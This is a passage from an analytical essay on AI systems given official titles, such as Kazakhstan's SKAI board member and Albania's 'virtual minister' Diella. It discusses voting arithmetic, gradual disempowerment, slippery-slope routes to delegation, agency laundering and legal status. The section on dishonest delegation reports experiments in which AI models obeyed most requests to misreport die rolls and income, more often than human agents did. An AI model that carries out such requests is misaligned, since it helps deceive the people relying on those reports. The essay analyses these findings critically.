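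SKAI's training on 17 years of board papers has a similar weakness, because the papers give the official reasons for each decision, which may not be the real ones. If a past board approved a contract as a favour, the minutes would still give a respectable explanation, and the system could treat the decision as a good precedent. Properly structured training data, which the expert quoted by Fergana asked for, would not solve this problem, because well-organised records can still give misleading reasons.

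Events in late 2026 cast some doubt on the claim about "human factors". On 11 November, the authorities detained Zhakupov, who had presented SKAI as a "quantum leap", and the head of the railway company. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that both are under investigation for a suspected corruption-related offence. On 1 December, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and alleged widespread corruption going back to its earlier managers.

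None of this shows that SKAI failed. Investigators have not established that either man did anything wrong, and the president's allegations cover a period that began well before SKAI existed. A board can also act only on matters brought to it, and human directors and auditors with far more experience sat on the same board.

One of President Tokayev's complaints bears directly on SKAI's work, though. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Omirgazy, 2026) reports him saying that 57% of the fund's purchases made without competition were deals between companies inside the group. The fund also writes its own purchasing rules, does the buying and checks whether it has followed the rules, which he called a clear conflict of interest. He also criticised ineffective boards of directors. SKAI's report at its first meeting was about purchasing, and a system with all the data could easily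 find the share of deals that stay inside the group. SKAI may have reported that share to the board in private, but the figure publicised for its debut was one that the prime minister wanted to hear. Tokayev cited the uncomfortable 57% figure in public a year later.

This shows that it is difficult to decide what would count as an improvement. Samruk-Kazyna is supposed to increase the value of its assets, but Smolina notes that it must also carry out projects of national importance, and that the state regulates many of its companies' prices. A 75% rise in domestic purchases counts as success under the government's instructions, but it may cost the fund money if foreign goods were cheaper. Software can estimate that cost. How much the country should pay to support local factories is a political choice, and data on past decisions can show only how earlier boards made it.

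### Whether the software needs a seat

Even if SKAI and Aiden are as useful as their sponsors say, a sceptic can argue that the same software could send its analysis to every director before each meeting without having a title, a seat or a vote. Romanek made much the same objection to VITAL in 2014.

Samruk-Kazyna's own use of AI is evidence for the objection. SKAI is the name of a family of programs, and the board member is one of them. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, the fund is deploying AI assistants in seven areas, including purchasing, finance, investment and risk, and plans to combine them into a single assistant for staff. These assistants hold no office. Directors also used AI as an adviser in 2025. According to the report's chapter on the board, they used it to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations "to support decision-making".

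Zhakupov replied that a seat takes digital technology beyond particular processes and makes it "part of the management philosophy". This argument is thin, but there is a more practical one. Staff use an AI assistant when they think of it, and managers who expect an awkward answer can avoid asking. An AI member receives the papers for every meeting and has to respond to every item. A seat could therefore guarantee that the analysis takes place, covers subjects the managers would rather skip, and reaches all the directors at once.

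A board could also get these advantages by passing a resolution that requires the system to write an analysis of every agenda item, with a copy for each director. The resolution could not give the system a vote, but it might otherwise work better than a seat, since it could also specify who writes the system's question and require the board to keep a record of the answer.

A hypothetical example shows when giving an AI system a vote would help. Six directors face a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and they toss a coin if they split evenly. The board then gets the answer right 83.7% of the time. The table compares this figure with the results of three ways of adding an AI system.

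| Arrangement | Chance that the board is right |
|---|---|
| Six directors without the system | 83.7% |
| The system votes, is right 70% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes | 87.4% |
| The system votes and always agrees with the chief executive | 83.7% |
| The system has no vote, but its advice makes each director right 75% of the time | 89.6% |

An independent seventh vote raises the chance of a correct decision by almost four percentage points. A vote that copies the chief executive's adds nothing, because it changes the result only when the six directors are evenly split, and in an even split the chief executive is as likely to be wrong as right. It therefore matters that the fund's own management supplies SKAI. If the system learns mainly from managers' papers, its vote will tend to follow theirs, and the board will have gained a second vote for management rather than an independent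 opinion.

In the last row, advice that makes every director slightly better does more good than the extra vote. The figure for advice is optimistic, because directors who all rely on the same advice will tend to make the same mistakes, and some may stop thinking for themselves. The comparison still favours the sceptic, because most of the benefits the sponsors promise, such as wider reading and a longer memory, come from informing the human directors, which an AI could do equally well from outside the board.

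IHC gave Aiden a non-voting place on its board, but its chief executive credits the system with better decisions, better risk management and recommendations the company has implemented. If those claims are true, IHC's case also shows that an AI system can improve a board's decisions without voting on them.

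## The view that the appointments make real delegation easier

People who hold the third view argue that giving an AI system a title gets everyone used to the idea that it can hold an office, which makes it easier to hand the system real decisions later. Their worry is about those later decisions, so it applies even if software can already influence a board without a vote, as IHC says Aiden Insight does.

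SKAI's apparent lack of influence today therefore does not refute this view. Under this view, an institution that has given a system an empty title should also be more likely to give it power than one that uses the same software without a title. Governments and companies are giving AI more work anyway. If an AI minister gained powers by 2035, but ministries without one had delegated just as much, the title would have made no difference.

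### Losing control without deciding to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human control to AI, whereas most warnings describe a sudden one. In this account, no AI system needs to seek power, and nobody makes a single decision to hand it over. The paper starts from two ways people keep governments and companies roughly in line with what they want. People do this deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a clerk can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever lived without it.

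If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most of this work, organisations that insist on human judgement will fall behind those that don't. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but people lose leverage over institutions that no longer need them. The paper compares such institutions to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to citizens because they don't need their taxes. The effects also spread, because companies that profit from AI can lobby for rules that allow more of it. Elections and ministers could remain even as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

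In this argument, competition drives delegation, so a company under pressure will automate its purchasing whether or not an AI system sits on its board. A title could still affect how quickly this happens. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI systems partly because the systems, if successfully controlled, don't take bribes or build up power of their own. Albania's prime minister recommended Diella on the same grounds, saying she has no cousins, "because cousins are a big issue in Albania", according to Pillay (2025), in *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government*.

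One of the paper's authors has since applied the argument to Diella in *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, which predicts that people will quickly get used to AI in government and that many small shifts will hide how much is changing. It also predicts that small countries will go further than large ones, because they can move faster and have fewer human candidates to choose from. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) concerns much more advanced systems, but it suggests why an official position might make delegation easier. It argues that institutions delegate partly to look objective, and that a machine's claim to objectivity is strongest in fields too complex for humans to check.

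The appointments still fall far short of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and cannot realistically regain it, and it treats dependence or temporary delegation as insufficient. Kazakhstan's government can remove SKAI from the board at any time. The appointments therefore bear only on an early part of the argument, which is whether people hand over decisions and whether doing so makes the decisions harder to take back. They may be most useful as evidence. A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and the minutes and decrees of boards and cabinets could help supply them.

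### From a symbol to a rule

The claim that a symbolic step leads to a real one is a slippery slope argument. The American law professor Eugene Volokh wrote a long article on such arguments in 2003. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, he points out that one decision can make another more likely in many ways. Evidence that a decision works in one of these ways does not show that it works in the others.

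People sometimes take a small step because they want it to lead to a larger one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban and called a ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic". He thought its real use was to prepare the public for confiscation. Deep Knowledge Ventures may have had a similar aim when it linked VITAL's vote to the goal of software that could run a portfolio alone. A small step can also lead to a larger one that nobody planned. Volokh argues that people tend to assume an existing rule has a good justification, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same justification. Someone who hears that Albania has an AI minister to fight corruption might conclude that AI is good at fighting corruption, although the appointment is no evidence of that.

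AI appointments could start a slide toward real delegation through the law, because once an AI holds a title, someone has to decide which rules apply to it. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that Diella's avatar argued in a speech to Albania's parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". In Kazakhstan, company law allows only natural persons to be directors. According to Unicase's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna answered a shareholders' association by citing the fund's own special statute, which provides only that the shareholder elects the board. Unicase, a law firm, objects that this reading could also raise the question of whether companies may serve as directors, which Kazakhstan's domestic law does not provide for.

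Some advocates reason this way. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) notes that some legal systems already let one company act as a director of another. If a country's law also allowed an AI system to be a director, and the technology could do the job, a company could lawfully appoint an "autonomous director". The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because a company that serves as a director has legal personality, and a claimant can sue it.

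If titles create legal categories, legislators or stock exchanges will write rules for AI members and cite an existing appointment as the reason. A new law restating that directors must be human would count against this, as would a court ruling that treated a title as having no legal effect. Albania's Constitutional Court came close to such a ruling. It reasoned that the decrees behind Diella's appointment created no new ministry, according to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026).

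Records can reflect an AI's title before the law does. The Kazakh stock exchange already counts SKAI among the fund's board members. Unicase has raised procedural questions, such as whether somebody else would sign SKAI's ballot in a postal vote. Once the fund has a written procedure for such questions, it will work as well for an AI member with real power as for a symbolic one.

The fund's board approves share issues and large borrowings, and Unicase advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision because of SKAI's part in it. An investor who holds bonds that the board approved therefore has a financial reason to want SKAI's seat to be lawful.

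The exchange's count is weak evidence by itself, because a list is easy to correct. A meeting that reached its quorum only because the system was counted would be much stronger evidence, as would a decree that was invalid without the system's approval. If SKAI stayed on the list for years and no result ever depended on it, the appointment would have changed the records but transferred no power.

### Small steps, lost skills and imitation

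A government that would never let an AI system take over all its contracts at once might hand them over gradually. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes* discusses the theory that people resist a large loss of liberty but tolerate a series of small ones. Suppose a ministry lets a system award contracts worth up to €10,000 without a human check, and doubles the limit every year in which nothing goes badly wrong. After seven such years the limit is €1.28 million. No single doubling looks dramatic, and good results on small contracts are weak evidence of how the system will handle large ones, which attract more determined cheats.

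A title could help here because an order that moves a task to an existing minister looks like routine administration, while one that moves it to a computer program invites questions. Albania is a good place to test this because its government has said that it will move tender decisions to Diella in steps. Cary Coglianese, an American law professor whom Pillay interviewed, suggests measuring such steps by how much a decision affects people and how independently the system makes it. Evidence for the mechanism would be limits on both that rise over time, and evidence against it would be limits that stay the same for years or fall after a mistake.

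Delegation also becomes harder to reverse when people lose the ability to do the work themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI replaces human expertise, lost skills and money already spent make it hard to revoke or renegotiate the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss can begin earlier, because employers stop training people for tasks they expect to automate. For example, a procurement office might stop hiring junior analysts as soon as the minister announces that an AI system will evaluate bids, and find five years later that nobody can check the system's work.

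U4, which publishes research on corruption, argues that automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated decisions, can be a strength in a case like Diella's. This is plausible if officials mostly override a system to help their friends, because fewer overrides would then mean less corruption. But the same tendency would stop an honest official from correcting a mistake, and it would help anyone who had tampered with the system.

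The number of overrides is therefore hard to interpret. A better test is to switch the system off for a month without warning and see whether the staff can still do the work. Another is to slip a few bad recommendations into the papers and count how many the human members catch. If they catch as many after three years as at the start, they have not lost the habit of checking.

The last mechanism is imitation, and lawyers' articles show how it could work. In *The rise of AI board members*, published by the International Bar Association, Bana and Julka (2026) list VITAL, Einstein, Aiden Insight and SKAI as stages in a worldwide change. They add that Lloyds Banking Group's pilot of an AI system in its board operations "may establish an important precedent". They also write that VITAL "earned actual voting rights", but their source is the 2017 article in which Kaminskiy described VITAL as an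 observer. VITAL's doubtful vote in a small fund has thus become a precedent for large companies, and a later board that cites it may give its own AI system a real vote.

The same article shows the limits of imitation. Bana and Julka say that directors cannot delegate their duties to AI and that most organisations are not ready to appoint a system formally. Governments are hesitant too. Albania's neighbours are watching Diella with "curiosity and caution", according to the Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister*. Imitation has been quicker inside Albania, at least in speeches. *Democracy Meets AI*, by Nikolic, describes Edi Rama's promise of 83 digital assistants for members of parliament, which Rama called Diella's children, but an assistant has a much smaller role than a minister. For imitation to support the normalization view, later appointments would have to carry at least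 as much power as the ones they copy, because a series of weaker copies would look more like a fashion.

### Why a title may hold delegation back

All five mechanisms depend on people accepting an odd appointment, but people may instead look harder at the system and pass rules against it.

Diella has attracted far more scrutiny than an ordinary procurement program would. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers took the decrees to the Constitutional Court. DW reported that the government had given no details of the system's training data, code or human supervision, and quoted an IT specialist who called Diella "just a chatbot". Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports lawsuits and corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. Prosecutors might have investigated them anyway, but few foreign newspapers would have covered it if the chatbot had been unnamed.

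By contrast, US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI at the end of 2024, over twice as many as a year earlier, according to Pillay, though few people could name one. Company law is also lenient about quiet use. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that directors' decisions to adopt AI are well protected against claims that they breached their duty to act in the company's interests. A board can buy a forecasting program as an ordinary business judgement, but it has to explain why the law allows it to give that program a seat.

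The Albanian ruling is the best evidence for this argument, though it supports it only in part. Albanian Daily News reports that the court said the use of AI cannot create or expand public powers. Yet the court rejected the challenge, partly because the decrees behind Diella's title had no legal effect of their own to review and partly because the lawmakers lacked standing, the right to bring such a case. A later decree that gave the system real authority would be easier to challenge, and the challengers could cite the court's statement about public powers. On balance, the ruling makes formal delegation harder, but it would do little about an official who approves whatever the system recommends.

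Whether a title speeds up delegation overall depends on how often it provokes limits like these. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry using AI without a title has a 30% chance of letting the AI make binding decisions within ten years. A title raises that chance to 50% if no court or parliament intervenes, but a legal limit cuts it to 10%. If intervention has a 50% chance, the overall chance of delegation is still 30%. If intervention is more likely than that, people who want to delegate would do better without a title.

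Ridicule could have a similar effect. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril lists several flops, including a British candidate who promised to use software to become a "superhuman" member of parliament and won 99 votes. A 2023 live demonstration of Ion, Romania's "AI councilor", turned out to be staged, and Ion's website had stopped responding by early 2025. In *Albania's AI minister*, Tika calls Diella's appointment "avatar democracy". Coglianese expects governments to rely more on AI in any case, but he told Pillay that a catastrophic failure could slow them down, as Chernobyl slowed nuclear power.

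But people who ridicule these appointments may still accept software that makes decisions in practice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* explains that people judge an option partly by the alternatives around it, so a large step looks smaller once an even larger one is proposed. Next to an AI minister, a program that ranks bids for an official to sign looks moderate, even if the official signs whatever it recommends. A widely ridiculed appointment could therefore make real delegation easier, even if the appointed system never gains any power.

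### Tools that nobody announces

The most serious objection to the normalization view is that humans are indeed losing control of decisions, but titles have little to do with it. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that the right to decide can stay with one person while the power to shape the decision moves to whoever selects and drafts the documents. China's Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders. The eunuchs came to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and according to one history, their power eventually exceeded the chancellor's. The emperor still had the final say throughout. Niu thinks AI systems that search, rank and summarise documents are now in the eunuchs' position.

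Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suspects that these governments hide their failures inside the administration, but they may just have fewer failures. The figures fit both explanations, so the historical argument is more persuasive than the statistics.

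Corporate voting offers a closer parallel. Large investors hold shares in thousands of companies, and they pay firms called proxy advisers to recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) argues that this advice began as a way to coordinate shareholders' judgement and increasingly became a substitute for it. The advisers did not need a seat or a title for this to happen. Regulators and investors eventually noticed, and the advisers have begun to change how they work, so quiet delegation is not always permanent.

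Delegation to AI is hard even to notice. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study that estimates how much of an official document AI wrote, gives the highest possible score to a Chinese government notice about a scientific meeting with Montenegro. After discussing Diella, *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* reports that British members of parliament use ChatGPT to write speeches and that Sweden's prime minister has used it for a second opinion. Ferreira warns in *AI in the Boardroom* that companies that fail to adjust may find that AI has "quietly worsened their governance".

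This objection is probably right about where most delegation happens, and it fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues better than a focus on titles does. It is less clear that titles are a distraction. Diella's appointment led journalists and judges to ask who decides on Albania's contracts, which they might not have asked otherwise. A title distracts people only if they stop asking about the other software in use. The public may also be getting used to AI for reasons unrelated to any appointment. Coglianese expects acceptance to come from film recommendations and homework help, and if he is right, people will be just as willing to accept AI in a government that has no AI minister.

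### Testable predictions

The competing arguments lead to different expectations for the years up to the end of 2030:

- If titles create legal categories, at least one country will change its law to let an AI system count as a member of a board or cabinet, and the official explanation will cite an existing appointment.
- If powers follow titles, a system with a title will get written authority to make binding decisions before untitled systems that do the same work in the same country.
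- If a seat weakens checking, human members will catch fewer planted errors after a system joins the board than they did when it was only a tool.
- If institutions copy one another's appointments and build on them, new AI members will on average have stronger formal rights than the ones their sponsors cite.
- If scrutiny outweighs normalization, courts and parliaments will restrict titled systems more than untitled ones, and titled systems will end up with fewer binding powers.
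- If titles make no difference, auditors will find officials and directors approving AI results unread about as often in institutions without an AI appointment as in similar ones that have made one.

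## The view that the title shields the people responsible

The fourth view is that the people who chose, configured and paid for an AI system have less to explain when a decision goes wrong if the public thinks of the system as the decider. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), the state agency that built Diella, is under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The investigation helps the critics' case, but it also means that Diella's title has not kept investigators away from the agency.

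Politicians passed blame to others long before AI. *Bespoke scapegoats* (2023), a paper on scientific advisers in the Covid-19 pandemic, cites Weaver's 1986 observation that politicians often hand decisions to others even though they lose control over them. Voters react more strongly to harm than to benefits, so avoiding blame can matter more to a politician than claiming credit. But human experts can defend themselves and push the blame back, which the paper calls "biting back". An AI minister poses less of this risk because the government controls what it says in public.

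Giving an AI system a title may still fail to shield the people responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) notes that people disagree about whether to blame machines at all, and that someone may blame an AI system and its developers at the same time. People who are angry at Diella may therefore be no less angry at the government.

### Agency laundering and moral crumple zones

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give the accusation a precise form. A money launderer mixes illegal cash with legal income to hide where it came from. Someone who launders their agency mixes their own decision with the workings of a committee or a computer program, so that other people can't see whose decision it was. This happens when all five of these conditions hold:

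1. A person or institution is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It gives something else, such as a program, a causal part in those decisions.
3. It presents the program as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. This obscures how far the person or institution itself caused the results.
5. It therefore fails to account properly for what happened.

Their main example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee she knows will abolish it, and tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. If she had set up the committee because she believed in shared decisions, she would not be laundering her agency, even if she expected the same result. She would then owe her colleagues an explanation only for setting up the committee.

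Albania's government is responsible for public contracts, and it has presented Diella as incorruptible. If Diella also has a part in the decisions, the dispute is about the last two conditions. When a losing bidder asks why its offer failed, an official who replies only that Diella scored the bid is laundering responsibility, while one who explains the reasons and defends them is not.

Rubel and colleagues cite a real case in Houston, where the school district fired teachers partly because of scores from a private company's program. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district refused to correct individual mistakes because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone. Officials may also argue that nobody can be responsible for a system whose behaviour nobody could predict, an idea known as the "responsibility gap". Rubel and colleagues answer that this argument can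 itself be a way of laundering agency, because somebody still decided to use an unpredictable system.

Blame can also move from the machine to a person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This person protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

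Agency laundering describes an AI minister or director better than the crumple zone does, because the people who grant the title chose the system and can remove it, a power the operators at Three Mile Island lacked. The crumple zone fits lower-ranking officials. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that requiring human oversight shifts responsibility from agency leaders and suppliers to front-line staff. Leaders can promote the program as better than people, and point to the human oversight when someone objects.

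In the same ministry, the prime minister might credit Diella with clean contracts while a procurement officer who had ten minutes to check a ranking takes the blame for a bad one. SKAI's fellow directors are somewhere between the prime minister and the officer, because the government put SKAI on their board, but they can question its advice and vote against it.

### Whether people cheat more through a machine

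People who want a dishonest result may find it easier to have a machine produce it than to do so themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with 597 people in the United States. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report paid 35 cents, and reporting only sixes paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

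| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | about 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| The participant chose the program's training data | about 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 participants, everyone outside the control group could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

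Participants cheated most when they did not have to state the lie explicitly. The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the average reported rolls.

Ministers and boards mostly direct software in vague ways, by setting goals and choosing suppliers and data. An official who wants a friend's firm to win a contract would not need to name the firm. Asking the system to give more weight to local experience might be enough.

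The same research gives less support to the idea that delegating to a machine differs from delegating to a person. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they did so more with machines than with people. In a similar game about tax, participants wanted a machine to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than a human agent (85.0%).

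The larger difference was in obedience. Human agents carried out only roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, and an explicit ban on misreporting made them much more honest. Still, a government that replaces clerks with software may lose people who would have refused to rig a tender.

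*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people behave better, not worse, in a game about a risk that a whole group shares. It also describes an older experiment in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to pick the human agents who would give away the least. People can evidently use a human agent to do something they would rather not do themselves.

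### Whether a machine reduces the punishment

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an early experiment on whether delegating to a machine protects the person who delegated. They had 149 participants at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether a stranger's pay would depend on the participant's own answers or on an agent's. The agent was another person for some participants and an algorithm with the same error rate for the rest. The stranger could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4. The stranger set an amount for each possible case, such as a failure by the algorithm, without knowing which had occurred.

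In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, strangers awarded an average of 8.53 units to participants who failed through their own work and 12.96 to those who failed after delegating to an algorithm. Delegating to a person made almost no difference, at 8.26 units against 7.29. The researchers conclude that machines may help people escape punishment where human agents do not.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. Using the algorithm had a statistically significant benefit and using a person did not, but this does not show that the two benefits differ. The published figures imply that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five if machines and people shielded delegators equally well. There is also no clear evidence that participants tried to exploit the effect, since the share who delegated was not significantly higher with the algorithm (56%) than with a person (46%).

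*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which selfish advice from an AI reduced punishment about as much as the same advice from a person. Participants could keep 100 points, or take 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Then 633 Americans judged these choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each one. They spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, 4.33 if an AI had recommended it and 4.35 if a person had. They also thought people who followed selfish advice from an AI were more responsible than those who followed it from a person.

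People who followed bad advice received some leniency, whether the adviser was a human or a machine. Companies and ministries can already blame consultants and committees, so an AI member may add little protection.

Blame also depends on who carries out the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes a hacking scenario in which participants gave the human an average blame score of 93.8 and the AI 25.3. Where the human or AI had a medium degree of agency, participants put most of the blame on whichever one did the hacking. An official who signs a contract that an AI system recommended may therefore get little protection from blame, but might get more if the system awarded the contract itself.

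The law does not let an AI system bear fault, so a court has to divide the fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. Of those who passed the checks, 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. In a case where an AI had deleted a business's data, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault and did not want to put separate blame on the company that ran it.

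The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. The table shows three jurors who had first divided it the same way in a case about a leaked manuscript.

| | Victim | Company running the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
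| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved all of the AI's fault to the company. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion, and Juror C reduced the company's share. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's fault went to the victim or the user. The figure falls to 27% if proportional increases like Juror B's are excluded.

If voters reason in the same way, they will not shift all the blame back to the government when reminded that Diella cannot be responsible. They may put some of it on the officer who used the system, as in the accidents Elish describes, or on the bidder.

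It is unclear whether Diella's name, face and voice help to attract blame. Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm none of these, but thought a more human-like one could strongly affect the results. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing everyday AI systems as having self-control or feelings, but they did not vary how human the AI in their study seemed.

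### From the laboratory to public office

People who lie in the die-roll game are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport and, according to *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), to miss work without a reason. But these are minor offences that a person can commit alone, whereas rigging a €10 million contract takes accomplices and planning and can lead to prison. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their games leave out collusion. The finding that vague instructions make cheating easier probably applies to such fraud better than the percentages do, because it depends on how people excuse their own cheating.

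The punishment experiments could understate or overstate how well a title shields the people responsible. The researchers told participants whether someone in each case had delegated or taken advice. Agency laundering works by hiding this, so a real title may protect people better than the experiments suggest. But a minister has opponents, journalists and prosecutors who want to find the person responsible. A company director faces less scrutiny and may get more protection from an AI colleague.

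Executives seem to see human advisers as a better shield than AI, though. Leib and colleagues cite research by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms.

### How an appointment could make responsibility clearer

Supporters of these appointments reply that a public title attracts attention, which makes it easier to find the person who is answerable. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In Diella's case, it is formally the prime minister, Edi Rama. Rama told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). He also said that those who bear responsibility should have better intelligence,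 according to Gazeta Shqip's *Qëndrimi për IA në OKB, Rama*.

Rubel and colleagues discuss a court case that shows how this could work. A Wisconsin judge consulted a program's risk score before sentencing Eric Loomis. The state's supreme court allowed this because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence, but it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this avoids agency laundering because the judge still has to explain the sentence. A similar rule for Diella would require an official to justify each award with reasons that do not depend on Diella's score.

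Naming the prime minister as the person responsible is a weaker safeguard, because no prime minister can explain thousands of tenders. If junior officials have to explain them instead, they need enough time and authority to reject the system's recommendations. Otherwise, they will take the blame for decisions they had little control over.

Supporters can also point to logs. A procurement system could record every bid, the settings it used, the score it gave and any later change by an official. If the state auditor received a copy at once, the two records would no longer match if anyone altered a score afterwards. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. However, a log would not record a private phone call in which someone fixed the criteria before the tender opened, and it is little use if the agency under suspicion holds the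 only copy.

Logs might also deter officials from overriding a fair recommendation. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, evaluators spent 6.12 points punishing people who had acted selfishly against generous advice, compared with 5.41 for people who had acted selfishly without advice. An official whose records show that the system recommended the honest bidder could be worse off for choosing another bidder than an official who had no such system.

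To show that the title shields people, critics need a harmful decision that someone in authority blamed on the system, and evidence that this person then faced fewer questions or lighter penalties than others did after similar failures. Corruption at the agency that built the system is not enough to show this. To show that people remain accountable, supporters need a case in which the system made a mistake, a named person with real power over it explained the decision and accepted the consequences, and outsiders could check the explanation against the system's log.

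Researchers could also isolate the effect of the title by describing the same failed tender to several groups of voters and asking each group who should resign. The descriptions would differ only in whether the human minister had relied on a human adviser, an unnamed program or an AI minister. If fewer voters wanted the human minister to resign when the AI had a title, the critics would have evidence that the title itself shields the people responsible.

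## Whether the law allows an AI system to hold the office

Whether a title can shield anyone or carry any power depends partly on whether the law recognises it. In 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court left Diella's title in place because, in its view, Diella does not hold an office. Company law usually reserves board seats for people or companies, but an American law professor has described a way for software to run a company without sitting on its board.

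### What the Albanian decrees did

President Bajram Begaj appointed Edi Rama prime minister by decree 331 of 12 September 2025, and appointed Rama's cabinet by decree 333 of 15 September. According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), both decrees also make the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, the "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. This adds a duty to Rama's own job but does not appoint Diella in the way that a decree appoints a human minister.

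Sali Berisha, leader of the opposition Democratic Party, accused Begaj of seriously violating the constitution and promised to go to court, as Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reported. Thirty-nine of the party's deputies then asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the two passages. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law. They also said he had upset the balance between the branches of government and ignored the rules for appointing ministers.

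Diella's avatar had already defended the appointment in its speech to parliament. According to Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault*, it claimed to embody duty and transparency as strictly as any colleague. The court found that there was no minister, although the deputies thought Begaj had created an unlawful one and the government's script presented Diella as a lawful one.

### Why the court would not review the decrees

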